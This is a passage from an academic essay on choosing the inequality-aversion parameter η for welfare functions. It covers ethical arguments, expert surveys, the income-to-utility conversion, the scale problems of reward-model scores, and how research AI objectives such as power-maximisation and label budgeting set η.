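At η = 0.5, a less leaky bucket makes the donor worse off, because the planner responds by sending much more. At η = 1, the donor keeps 50 however much the bucket leaks. Solidarity requires an η above 1, because both sides gain from a smaller leak only in that range.

Buchholz and Schumacher expect most people to agree readily with this principle. But a utilitarian could reply that we have a reason to help more when helping becomes cheaper, and that the donor has no special claim to a share of the savings. The bound also depends on the recipient starting with nothing. If the recipient starts with 20, an η above 1 isn't enough to guarantee solidarity, because even at η = 2 the donor's consumption falls from 60 to 58 when the leak shrinks from 75 to 50 percent.

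Buchholz and Schumacher's other principles concern envy. In the strictest sense, envy is absent only if both sides consume the same amount. If anything leaks, the equation above gives equal consumption only when η is infinite. Buchholz and Schumacher therefore have the recipient compare their own consumption with what would be left of the donor's after a transfer. With a 75 percent leak, the donor's 50 would shrink to 12.5, which is what the recipient has at η = 1. This condition, the absence of envy in the absolute sense, makes the ratio between the two consumption levels equal to m, so η is exactly 1.

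People may care more about their position relative to others than about their own consumption. Buchholz and Schumacher apply the same allowance to these relative positions, and the ratio of the donor's consumption to the recipient's must then be the square root of m. With a 75 percent leak, m is 4, so the donor consumes twice as much as the recipient and η is exactly 2. They suggest that someone who finds both versions appealing should choose a value between 1 and 2.

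Under the usual test, however, a person envies anyone they would want to change places with, so a recipient who has 12.5 would envy a donor who has 50. The allowance for the leak removes this envy by definition. Greaves notes that Buchholz and Schumacher's conditions give values for η of 1, more than 1, 2 and infinity, and takes this variety as a sign that the motivation for the conditions is open to serious question. That seems right, because people who don't already have a view about η will find it hard to say which kind of envy matters. Buchholz and Schumacher concede that ethical judgements always involve some arbitrariness.

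### Utilitarians, prioritarians and Rawls

In the 1950s John Harsanyi argued that a planner should add up people's utilities, which implies an η of 0 when the scores are utilities.

Two people can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. Both prefer the toss because it offers each an expected utility of 5. A planner with an η of 1 ranks outcomes by the product of the utilities, which is 16 for the certain option and 9 for the toss, whichever way the coin lands. The planner therefore rejects the toss even though both people prefer it. Any η above 0 creates a conflict like this in some case. Harsanyi proved that if individuals and society both follow the standard rules for choosing under risk, and society never overrules a unanimous preference, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of utilities.

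The same planner can still have a positive η on income, like the utilitarian who takes η from British saving data. Greaves cites Harsanyi for the view that risk aversion and inequality aversion may be too closely linked for any model of rational choice to vary them separately.

Critics have two main replies. The first is that Harsanyi's utilities represent people's choices between gambles, and it takes a further argument to show that they also measure how well a life is going. The second is that once the coin has landed, one person has 1 and the other has 9. The loser's agreement to the toss may make the outcome fair, but it doesn't make the loser's life better, so someone who ranks outcomes by how people's lives actually go can still think this one worse.

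Prioritarians add up a transformed version of well-being, in which each further unit counts for less the better off a person already is. The legal scholar Adler equates giving greater moral weight to benefits to the worse-off with endorsing the Pigou–Dalton principle for well-being. Prioritarianism therefore requires an η above 0 on well-being, but it doesn't determine how far above. If one person's well-being is 2 and another's is 8, an extra unit for the first counts 1.15 times as much as one for the second at η = 0.1, 4 times as much at η = 1, and 64 times as much at η = 3. All three values are consistent with prioritarianism, but they would often lead to different policies.

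Some egalitarians reject the whole family of formulas, whatever the value of η. They think inequality is bad because of how people's lives compare, and Greaves explains that no sum of separate contributions from each person can represent this view.

Economists often associate Rawls with maximin, the rule of making the worst-off person as well off as possible, and usually model it as an infinite η. Rawls meant his own principle for the basic institutions of a society, so it isn't obvious that he would have wanted maximin used in every policy choice.

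Supporters of maximin have a reason to reject every finite value of η. Suppose the worst-off person has a score of 1 and everyone else has 10. At η = 5, a small loss to the worst-off person counts 100,000 times as much as an equal loss to anyone else, so gains of the same size to slightly more than 100,000 others would outweigh it. A popular AI system has far more users than that, and raising η only raises the number of people required. But a maximin planner would refuse a large benefit to a billion people to spare one person a trivial loss, and few people accept that.

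### Why η might not be constant

Everything so far assumes that one value of η is right at every level of welfare. That assumption follows from the condition that multiplying every score by the same number must leave the ranking unchanged. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026) split that condition into two axioms and argue that a society may have good reason to keep only one.

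Under the axiom of increasing inequality aversion, a society that prefers an unequal outcome to an equal one must still prefer it when everyone's utility shrinks in the same proportion. Such a society may care more about equality as it becomes better off. Under decreasing inequality aversion, the preference for the unequal outcome must still hold when everyone's utility grows in the same proportion. A constant η satisfies both axioms.

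Emergency medicine is their main example of the first axiom. Hospitals normally give priority to the sickest patients, but in a crisis many switch to the patients most likely to survive. New York State's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in a flu pandemic, for example, made saving the most lives the primary goal. In a simple version of Echenique and colleagues' model, with scores between 0 and 1, the welfare v of an outcome is

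v = (1 − v) · average + v · minimum

so v determines how much the minimum matters, and the minimum in turn helps determine v. A weight of 0 on the minimum corresponds to an η of 0 and a weight of 1 to an infinite η. Solving for v gives

v = average / (1 + average − minimum)

For the two assistants, this gives 0.52 for the uneven version and 0.56 for the even one, so the company releases the even version. If all four quality scores were halved, the results would be 0.289 and 0.284, and the company would release the uneven version instead, a reversal that no fixed η can produce.

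In the hospital example, a ventilator raises the chance of survival from 10 to 20 percent for weak patients and from 50 to 100 percent for strong ones. When there are enough ventilators for 60 percent of patients, the weak get priority as long as they make up less than 20 percent of patients. When there are enough for only 20 percent, that limit falls to 15 percent. Some of this shift toward treating strong patients would happen even if inequality aversion stayed the same. If there are too few ventilators for all the weak patients, some of them stay at 10 percent whatever the hospital does, so treating the others doesn't raise the lowest chance of survival.

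Other cases favour the second axiom. When the Indonesian economy shrank by more than 13 percent in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the government directed scholarships to the poorest students. Echenique and colleagues also suggest that we might prefer $50,000 for each of two people to $95,000 for one and $25,000 for the other, because $25,000 is too close to poverty. If all these incomes doubled, we might prefer the unequal pair.

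Echenique and colleagues give no general rule for choosing between their two axioms, which have opposite implications. But their examples are a serious objection to a constant η. A company might reasonably want one value of η while its assistant is barely usable in any language and another once it works well in most.

### How far experts agree

Since the arguments don't determine a single value for η, one could ask experts. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed economists who had published on social discounting. They approached 627 and used responses from 197, of whom 173 recommended a value for η. The mean was 1.35, the median and the most common answer were both 1, and the answers ranged from 0 to 5.

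The median is some evidence of how much the ethical principles influence economists. At least half of the respondents chose an η of 1 or less, which is incompatible with both solidarity and the stronger proportional transfer principle. Drupp and colleagues warn that respondents may have interpreted η differently, some as a measure of fairness between rich and poor and others as a measure of how people prefer to spread their own consumption over time. η on its own also had no significant association with the discount rates the economists recommended, so many of them probably weren't working from a firm view about its value.

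In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers who had written on discounting. The mean η was 1.4 in both groups, although the researchers had expected philosophers to be more averse to inequality than economists. The medians were 1.3 for philosophers and 1.0 for economists, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

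This is weak evidence of agreement. Of the 46 philosophers contacted, 29 replied, but only 15 gave any numbers, and some questions received as few as 10 answers. With so few answers, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Only one philosopher commented on η, recommending 0 for wrongful harm to future generations, such as climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. For this philosopher, the right value depends on who caused the harm, which no social welfare function based only on people's scores can reflect. The published version of the study, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), warns that the apparent agreement hides important differences over how to bring ethics into the evaluation of climate policy.

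### Lower bounds and reasons

Del Campo and colleagues found three studies that derive values of η from ethical principles. None of them gives an upper limit, though most of the principles support a value of 1 or more. Ethical argument is therefore more useful for ruling out low values than for choosing among higher ones, and even the lower bounds hold only for people who accept the principles.

Ethical argument also supplies reasons for a value, which help to show where it applies. Greaves lists reasons for disliking unequal consumption. Extra consumption benefits the rich less, people suffer from comparing themselves with those around them, and some philosophers think unequal resources or unequal lives are bad in themselves. If the company's users never find out how well the assistant serves speakers of other languages, the harm from comparison gives the company no reason to raise η, but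 the other reasons may still apply.

For the two assistants, the even version ranks higher only when η is above about 1.54, so a bound of 1 doesn't settle which to release. Someone who accepts the stronger proportional transfer principle for quality scores should release the even version. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi, and thinks the scores already measure utility, should release the uneven one. Someone who accepts only solidarity still has to choose a value for η.

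## Whether a value estimated on incomes fits a machine's scores

Economists most often quote values of η between 1 and 2, which come from studies of income. A machine objective contains scores, such as the quality of help on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimate of η applies only to the quantity it was estimated on, and a developer who uses it for another quantity without converting it can make the opposite decision.

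### From income to utility

A value of η estimated on incomes combines diminishing marginal utility with any priority that society gives to people whose lives are going badly. Kaplow and Weisbach (2011), in *Discount Rates, Social Judgments, Individuals' Risk Preferences, and Uncertainty*, object that much of the literature on discounting conflates the two, and offer a formula that separates them.

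Suppose that 1 percent more income raises a person's utility by 1 − ε percent, where ε (epsilon) is below 1. The utility of an extra dollar is then proportional to income^(−ε). Let α be society's aversion to inequality of utility. Society weights each unit of utility by utility^(−α), which is proportional to income^(−α(1−ε)). Multiplying the two gives the social value of an extra dollar, so inequality aversion on income is

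η = ε + α(1 − ε)

If ε is 0.5 and life satisfaction measures utility, the British survey estimate of 0.48 for α corresponds to an inequality aversion of 0.74 on income. With the same ε, an income value of 1.5, which is typical of the tax estimates, corresponds to an α of 2.

If one person has an income of $10,000 and another has $40,000, an η of 1.5 makes an extra dollar count eight times as much for the poorer person. With an ε of 0.5, the dollar does that person twice as much good, so the remaining factor of four must come from priority for the worse-off. The richer person's utility is only twice the poorer person's, so α must be 2 to produce that factor (2² = 4).

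A developer whose scores already measure utility should therefore use 2. Using 1.5 would give the worse-off person a weight of 2.8 instead of 4. It would also lead the company with two assistants, where the threshold is about 1.54, to release the uneven version instead of the even one.

The error can also go the other way. Rearranging the formula gives

α = 1 + (η − 1) / (1 − ε)

so the conversion raises values above 1, lowers values below 1 and leaves 1 where it is. A utilitarian with an ε of 0.5 has an η of 0.5 on income and an α of 0. Putting 0.5 into an objective made of utilities would count diminishing marginal utility twice. Above 1, a second effect is larger. Utilities are closer together than incomes, so it takes a higher exponent to give the worse-off the same priority.

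Economists disagree about ε, and the result depends heavily on it. Layard and Oparina note that economists typically attribute all the curvature of a welfare function on incomes to the diminishing marginal utility of money. On that reading, α is 0 whatever the income estimate is, and the company should release the uneven version. The same income value of 1.5 can therefore support releasing either version of the assistant.

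The formula also fails when ε is above 1, as it is in the British saving data. The usual utility function is then negative at every income, and a higher α would appear to lower η. Adding a constant can make utility positive, but then the answer depends on the constant. The more general formula is

η = ε + α · (percentage rise in utility from 1 percent more income)

Suppose utility is the logarithm of income divided by $1,000, which makes ε equal to 1 and utility zero at an income of $1,000. With α at 0.48, η is 1.69 for someone on $2,000 and 1.12 for someone on $50,000. If we instead set utility to zero at $100, the two figures fall to 1.16 and 1.08, even though people spend and save as before.

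### A zero and a common unit

Machine scores have the same problem. The uneven assistant scores 0.9 for the major language and 0.4 for the minor one, while the even assistant scores 0.6 and 0.55. At η = 2 the even assistant ranks higher, but adding 1 to every score puts the uneven one ahead.

| Scores | Uneven, at η = 2 | Even, at η = 2 | Even version wins when η is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.554 | 0.574 | 1.54 |
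| With 1 added | 1.612 | 1.575 | about 4.15 |

The uneven version now ranks higher, although no user gets better or worse help than before. The power mean responds to ratios between scores, and 0.9 is 2.25 times 0.4, while 1.9 is only 1.36 times 1.4.

A company could make this change by accident. Suppose each score is the share of test questions answered correctly, and someone doubles the length of the test by adding questions that both assistants always get right in both languages. Each score x becomes (x + 1)/2. Halving every score doesn't change how a power mean ranks the assistants, so the added questions have the same effect on the ranking as adding 1 to every score. A company with η fixed at 2 would therefore switch assistants.

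The unit of the scores matters as well. Suppose the graders for the major language gave three times the fair score. The corrected scores are 0.3 and 0.4 for the uneven version and 0.2 and 0.55 for the even one. The even version now ranks higher at η = 0 and the uneven one at η = 2, so both results have reversed. The result at η = 1 stays the same because the correction divides both versions' products by three.

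*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) sets out which comparisons between people each welfare function requires. It considers an AI system that chooses policies for a whole society and whose objective is a power mean of the citizens' utilities. The welfare function must treat people alike, respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options without regard to a third. Few functions meet these conditions and the further requirement that the ranking stay the same when the utilities change in a way that carries no information, such as a shift of a scale that has no true zero.

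| What the scores let us compare | Example | Usable values of η |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Ann prefers A to B | none |
| Gains and losses | Ann gains more than Ben loses | 0 |
| Levels | Ann is worse off than Ben | ∞ |
| Gains, losses and levels | both of the above | 0 or ∞ |
| Ratios, with a true zero and a common unit | Ann is twice as well off as Ben | any |

The dispute over whether η should be 1, 1.5 or 2 therefore makes sense only for measures in the last row. The product, at η = 1, is a partial exception, since it needs a true zero for each person but no common unit. Incomes belong there because nobody disputes what zero dollars means and everyone's dollars are the same size. Asking people to report their satisfaction between fixed limits doesn't put utilities in that row. Berdoz and Wattenhofer require such limits but warn that these don't make people's answers comparable,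 because two people can both answer 7 out of 10 and mean different things.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

Many developers score an AI model's answers with a reward model, a program that they train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on this method. In its most common form, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer has a reward r, and the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

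1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between rewards. Adding 1 to every reward leaves those choices unchanged, so a developer can't infer from the choices where zero is. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) notes that the rewards are unique only up to such a constant. Many of them may also be negative, and a power mean doesn't work for negative values.

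The unit of the scores is also a convention. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), Bradley–Terry is a special case of a broader model, and it assumes that the noise in people's choices has a scale of 1. With that scale, a gap of one unit means annotators pick the better answer 73 percent of the time. If a company trained a separate reward model for each language group and one group picked the better answer 95 percent of the time, that group's gap would be 2.9 units. Its members might care more about the difference, or they might just have read the answers more carefully.

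Most developers pool everyone's choices instead of training separate models. This produces one reward per answer and no score for any person, so η has no distribution to apply to. Halpern and colleagues explain why such data can't identify the more egalitarian choice. For example, one answer might give every annotator a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The utilities have the same sum under both answers, but a higher product under the first. If each annotator compares the two answers once, half will choose each one, which is the same split an indifferent population would produce.

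Even the plain sum of utilities can be impossible to learn from anonymous comparisons. Suppose seven in ten annotators would gain one unit from answer A compared with B, and three in ten would lose three units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 53 percent of comparisons although it lowers average utility by 0.2. A population in which everybody gains 0.1 from A would produce about the same win rate. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports the general result that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

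Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach a more hopeful conclusion under stronger assumptions. They describe each person by how much that person likes each feature of an answer, and they assume that a developer can ask about any combination of features. One comparison per person is then enough to find the answer with the highest total utility, but not to find out how unequally an answer would treat people.

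One population might disagree only about length, with half wanting long answers and half short ones, and another only about formality. Any single question splits either population evenly. But a very long answer would delight half of the first population and annoy the rest, while leaving everyone in the second about equally satisfied. A developer who wants to avoid large inequalities needs to know which population the users belong to.

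Asking each person two questions can show whether people disagree about length or about formality. The first offers a long, slightly formal answer or a short, slightly casual one. The second offers a long, slightly casual answer or a short, slightly formal one. If people disagree about length, each person picks the long answer both times or the short answer both times. If they disagree about formality, each person picks one long answer and one short one. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, as can one question that asks whether the person strongly prefers an answer. Halpern and colleagues also mention asking for the best of three answers and recording how long people take to decide.

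Asking annotators the same question twice also helps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split can come from a lasting disagreement, from random answers or from people who have no preference but must choose. In a lasting disagreement, two annotators disagree half the time but nobody contradicts their own earlier answer. If the answers are random, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict others. Forced answers from people with no preference would look the same as random ones, so the developer also has to let people abstain.

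These methods recover what each person wants much better than how much it matters to them. Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength, so nobody cares more than anybody else about what the assistant does. This makes utilities comparable by assumption. They also note that the product of utilities requires every utility to be positive, which their questions don't guarantee. Richer comparisons are worth collecting, but they don't put reward scores in the last row of the table.

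### What it would take to repair the scale

The most direct remedy is to estimate η again on the machine's own scores. Researchers could adapt Layard and Oparina's survey to ask people how important it is to raise quality from 0.4 to 0.5 compared with raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. If people think a small gain is worth four times as much at 0.4 as at 0.9, η is 1.71 on the original scores and 4.54 on the scores with 1 added. Each value is above the threshold for its own scale, so the company releases the even version either way. A new estimate can therefore compensate for an arbitrary zero, as long as it is used only on the scale for which it was estimated.

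The survey would have to describe what help at each level is like, and the company would have to repeat the survey whenever the test changed. As with the surveys on income and health, the result would depend on the wording and on how well people understood the questions. Layard and Oparina could cite evidence that the points on the life satisfaction scale are evenly spaced, such as the finding that when people answer twice, their answers vary by similar amounts at every level. A company would have to run such checks on its own scores.

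Asking people to judge single allocations may not work at all. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two recipients and two goods, in which people answer a separate question about who should get each good. Someone who only wants each recipient to get something has no reason to favor either recipient in either question, because they care about the combination.

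Another remedy is to anchor the scale by giving zero a meaning. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) measures a person's welfare from an AI system against what they would get if it chose at random between the two options. The language company might use the quality of a free translation tool as its baseline. If that quality is 0.3 for both groups, subtracting it leaves scores of 0.6 and 0.1 for the uneven assistant and 0.3 and 0.25 for the even one. The even assistant then already wins at η = 1. The choice of baseline therefore needs its own justification, because it partly determines how much weight the worse-off group gets, which people expect η to determine. Anyone whom the system serves worse than the baseline has a negative score, which a power mean can't handle.

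A developer could put everyone's scores on a common scale by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1. But this treats someone who uses the assistant for jokes as having as much at stake as someone who uses it to understand a prescription. Letting people report their own stakes would avoid this, but they could then gain by exaggerating. One solution that Wojtowicz and colleagues study is to count only which option each person prefers in each case. This discards the strength of each preference, which a welfare function with a positive η needs.

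A developer can also avoid choosing a zero point for utility by using a different welfare function. Ge and colleagues consider the average utility minus a penalty proportional to its standard deviation, which ranks outcomes the same way after we add 1 to everyone's utility. But if the penalty is 1.5 times the standard deviation, this function prefers an outcome where two people have utilities of 1 and 1 over one where they have 1 and 3, even though the second is worse for nobody. We can't work out how large the penalty should be from an estimate of η based on incomes.

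A developer who measured preferences in money could use the income estimates directly. Suppose a user with an income of $10,000 would pay $10 for the even version, and a user with an income of $50,000 would pay $60 to keep the uneven one. At an η of 1.5, a dollar counts about 11 times as much for the poorer user, so the $10 outweighs the $60. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) suggests using willingness to pay and choices between lotteries to measure how strongly people prefer an answer, and reports that people preferred models trained on feedback of this kind. But Layard and Oparina warn that stated willingness to pay depends on the type of question and often barely responds to the size of the benefit. Lottery choices bring back Harsanyi's problem of whether attitudes to risk measure how well a life is going.

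Years of healthy life also have a natural zero and a common unit, and surveys have estimated η for them. Those estimates would suit an AI system that allocates medical treatment, where developers can predict the effect on health. Few of a general assistant's benefits can be measured in years of healthy life.

### Why an ethical argument doesn't avoid the problem

A value of η chosen on ethical grounds is also specific to a particular scale. The stronger proportional transfer principle requires an η above 2. If its percentages are percentages of income and ε is 0.5, α must be above 3. If they are percentages of utility, α must be above 2, which is equivalent to an η above only 1.5 on income. On the original quality scores, the even assistant was better under the principle. With 1 added to every score, the minor language gains about 11 percent and the major one loses about 16 percent, so the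 principle no longer determines which assistant is better.

Kaplow and Weisbach think that ethics should determine α and evidence about individuals should determine ε. Suppose someone insists on an η of 2 for income. They would have to think that adding up utilities isn't egalitarian enough if extra money turned out to benefit rich and poor almost equally, and that it's too egalitarian if ε turned out to be above 2. An ethical principle shouldn't depend on facts about how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer. The argument is convincing if utility is all that matters. Someone who thinks unequal resources are bad in themselves could still defend a fixed η on income, but would need a separate argument for any value they applied to a machine's scores.

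Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities requires a common unit but not a true zero. Applying maximin requires knowing only who is worst off. People who find both too extreme and want a value in between need a more informative scale than either, with a true zero. For an AI assistant, they would have to say what a score of zero means for a user.

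## How existing machine objectives got their value

Some researchers have built machine objectives with a positive η. One group has tried to learn its value from a decision-maker's choices, another derived it from a principle, and others picked values to compare in an experiment. Their systems are research prototypes that ran in simulations or on existing data, and none is used to decide how a product treats its users.

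### Learning it from a decision-maker

Pardeshi and colleagues learn p from an official's past choices between pairs of policies. Their program takes as input the utility each policy would give each person. It then searches for the p, and if necessary the weight on each person, that reproduce the most choices.

A choice that affects only two people, or two equal groups, reveals at most whether η is above or below one threshold, such as the 1.54 for the two assistants. With three or more, a choice can fit two separate ranges of η. Suppose three groups would score 0.11, 0.11 and 0.8 under one policy and 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 under another. The first policy ranks higher when η is below about 0.4, because its average is higher, and when η is above about 8.3, because its minimum is higher. The second ranks higher between those values. An official who chooses the first policy could therefore be almost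 indifferent to inequality or extremely averse to it.

With more people, the ranking can switch more often, so the program needs more comparisons. If the weights are known, that number grows slowly. Under the bound that Pardeshi and colleagues prove, going from 18 people to 100 million multiplies it by only five or six. If the program also has to learn the weights, the number grows slightly faster than the population, and they warn that the computation could become impractical for a whole country.

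These are worst-case guarantees, which usually require far more data than a program needs in practice. Taken literally, the guarantee for 18 people with known weights requires about 4 million comparisons. With that many, there is a 95 percent chance that the program's accuracy in predicting the official's choices is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. If the official makes random mistakes in 10 percent of the recorded choices, the program needs about one and a half times as many comparisons, and if the rate is 40 percent, it needs 25 times as many.

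Pardeshi and colleagues tried the method on data from an American nonprofit whose volunteers deliver donated food. In an earlier project, researchers had estimated how much each of 18 participants, including donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organizations, would like a donation to go to any of several hundred organizations, based on factors such as travel time and the neighbourhood's poverty rate. Those estimates served as the utilities.

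The inequality in this example is therefore in how satisfied 18 people are with a decision, and a high η protects whoever likes the decision least. That person might be a volunteer who hates long drives rather than someone who is short of food.

Pardeshi and colleagues used utilities from real people but simulated the judgements. They chose a value of p, used it to generate an imaginary official's judgements, added noise, and checked whether the program could recover p. In one test, the program received a noisy welfare figure for every option, and p was 2.72. This corresponds to an η of −1.72, so the official gives more weight to people who are already better off. In the other test, the program received only the official's preference between two options, and p was −1.62, or an η of 2.62.

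In the pairwise test, the program's predictions became steadily more accurate with more data and less noise, but the p it recovered varied more from run to run than in the first test. Pardeshi and colleagues repeated the pairwise test with p at 1.62 and got much more consistent values. They suggest that changing p affects the fit less when p is negative.

The uneven assistant shows why that could be. Raising η from 0 to 1 lowers its power mean from 0.650 to 0.600, while raising η from 10 to 11 lowers it only from 0.432 to 0.429. Once η is high, the lowest score almost determines the result, so officials with quite different values of η make nearly the same choices. This is a small problem for a developer who wants to predict an official's next decision of the same kind. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know the official's η, because a negative p means an η above 1, where most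 of the tax estimates and ethical lower bounds are.

Later work addresses the steps before and after this one. Ge and colleagues study how to learn people's utilities, which Pardeshi and colleagues take as given. Kim and colleagues propose portfolios that avoid the need for a single p.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) had already tried something similar on real government decisions in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, which studied Progresa, a Mexican anti-poverty programme. They used machine learning to estimate how much different households benefited, then looked for the welfare weights that would make the actual allocation the best one. This applies the logic of the inverse optimum to an aid programme instead of a tax schedule. Progresa gave priority to indigenous households, but those households also benefited more. Once the researchers accounted for that, the allocation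 implied that a given benefit counted for less when it went to an indigenous household.

A developer couldn't copy such weights as an η, because they depend on what kind of household receives the benefit, while a power mean with equal weights ignores who has which score. The study shows that the method can work without an imaginary official if someone can estimate the benefits. Whether an official's past choices deserve imitation is a separate question.

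### Deriving it from a principle

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) takes the prescriptive approach. It proposes an AI system that increases people's power to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing what those goals are. A person's score, X, is the effective number of goals the person could attain. To calculate it, the system takes a list of possible goals, estimates the probability that the person would reach each one if they tried, squares these probabilities and adds the squares.

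Someone who can bring about either of two outcomes for certain scores 1² + 1² = 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, can reach each outcome with a probability of one half and scores 4 × 0.5² = 1. Squaring the probabilities therefore rewards the system for making people's options reliable.

At any moment, the objective ranks outcomes by the sum of −X^(−ξ) over everybody, where ξ (xi) is a parameter that the designer must choose. Apart from a constant, this is Atkinson's formula with η = 1 + ξ. Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1, so η is 2.

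The reason given for this value of η concerns a person who could lose their last choice. Suppose Ann and Ben can each attain two goals. Each contributes −1/2, so the total is −1. If the system takes away one of Ann's goals, Ann's term alone falls to −1. Ben's term approaches zero as Ben gains goals but never reaches it, so the new total is always below −1. If Ben started with more than two goals, the original total was higher, so the change lowers it even more. With a lower η, Ben's gains could make up for Ann's loss.

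| η | Goals Ben must end up with to offset Ann's loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | about 6 |
| 1.9 | about 19 |
| 2 or more | no number is enough |

Like solidarity and the proportional transfer principles, this test sets a lower bound on η. Any value of 2 or more passes, and Heitzig and Potham use 2. Outside the extreme case, their objective still allows ordinary trade-offs. When people have many options, the system can take one from a person if someone with just as many gains two, or if someone with twice as many gains five. In the second case, a gain of four would only break even, because at an η of 2 an extra option counts a quarter as much for someone who has twice as many.

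The protection for Ann is also weaker than it sounds. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove that gains to k other people, who start with two goals each, can't make up for the loss of Ann's last choice as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this covers only one other person. With two others, the total starts at −1.5. If Ann falls to one goal and both others rise to five, the total rises to −1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −1.4, so the change counts as an improvement.

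Protecting Ann against gains to 1,000 such people would take an η of about 11, and against gains to a million, about 21. It takes more people to outweigh Ann if they are already well off, and if they have 100 goals each, more than 50 of them would have to gain. But an AI system with millions of users can easily benefit that many, so anyone who regards a last choice as a right would do better to make it a constraint than to rely on η.

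The 2026 paper also examines how far general principles determine the objective. One is a version of the Pigou–Dalton principle for power in bits, where someone with X goals has log₂ X bits. Moving one bit from a person with 16 goals to a person with 2 leaves them with 8 and 4. At η = 1, which ranks outcomes by the product, the transfer makes no difference, because 16 × 2 equals 8 × 4. Considering it an improvement requires η above 1. Together, the principles fix the shape of the formula and require ξ to be positive, but they don't set it to 1.

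Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality is "rather large" and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Someone who shares that concern has a reason to choose an η of at least 2 for the number of attainable goals, but that reason doesn't support using the same η for other measures, even closely related ones. If we measure power in bits, the same objective has an η of about 0.7 for a person with one bit and about 6.9 for a person with ten.

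The result also depends on which goals are listed. Heitzig and Potham note in an appendix that some goals come in many more variants than others. A list with forty holiday destinations and only one entry for learning to read would make people who can travel look far more powerful than people who can read. Changing η wouldn't correct that. One alternative they offer is to treat every possible state of the modelled world as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the model divides the world.

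So far there is little evidence about how such a system would treat people who compete for its help. The experiment in the 2025 paper had a single simulated person behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the AI agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test aversion to inequality between people. In the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham conjecture, without formal analysis, that the system would usually split a resource equally between two people, unless power rises very steeply with the amount a person has.

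### Choosing it for an experiment

Asking people to compare a language model's answers is expensive, so some developers use another AI model to predict what a particular person would prefer. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget of human labels when an AI model supplies the rest.

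In Ding and colleagues' objective, a person's score is one minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person. If the AI model assigns a 70 percent chance to the person's preferred answer, the squared error is 0.09, and buying the human label reduces it to zero. They add 0.5 to every score and put the results into Atkinson's formula, where their parameter ρ corresponds to 1 − η. The true labels aren't known in advance, so the program estimates the errors from the predictions of three other AI models. It then buys labels one at a time, always choosing the one that would raise estimated welfare most. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the best set of purchases for the estimated objective.

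The main comparison is between ρ = 1 and ρ = −5, which correspond to η = 0 and η = 6. But the second setting also gives double weight to a target group, a randomly chosen tenth of the population, so the two settings differ in more than inequality aversion. In the main experiments, the population consisted of four collections of 67 to 77 synthetic personas. A model supplied their preferences in place of human labels, and the program could buy a fifth of these preferences.

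Moving from the first setting to the second raised the target group's average score by 3.7 to 4.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The average for everyone fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the worst-off tenth scored lower in most of the collections. The double weight explains this otherwise strange result for an objective with an η of 6, because it led the program to use labels on target personas who were often doing well already.

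Ding and colleagues also varied the two parameters separately. With equal weights, raising η from 0 to 6 improved the score of the worst-off tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 points. With double weight on the target group, the same increase improved that score by 1.2 to 1.5 points and the overall average by 0.4 to 0.6, because each label bought for a target persona raises that persona's score, which lowers the value of the next label for that persona and sends more of the budget elsewhere. In this experiment, inequality aversion was most useful for limiting the harm caused by the extra weight on the target group.

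The effect with equal weights was small largely because the scores were close together. In the African collection, for example, the average score before any purchases was 0.82 overall and 0.77 for the worst-off tenth. With 0.5 added to both scores, an η of 6 gives an improvement at the lower score only 25 percent more weight than one at the average. Without the added 0.5, the difference would be 44 percent. For someone whose original score is 0.8, adding 0.5 makes the objective behave as if η were about 3.7.

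Ding and colleagues tried adding amounts from 0.1 to 1 and found that larger amounts helped the target group but hurt the worst-off tenth. They conclude that choosing this amount is part of specifying the program's priorities. At a score of 0.8, an η of 6 behaves like 5.3 if we add 0.1 and like 2.7 if we add 1.

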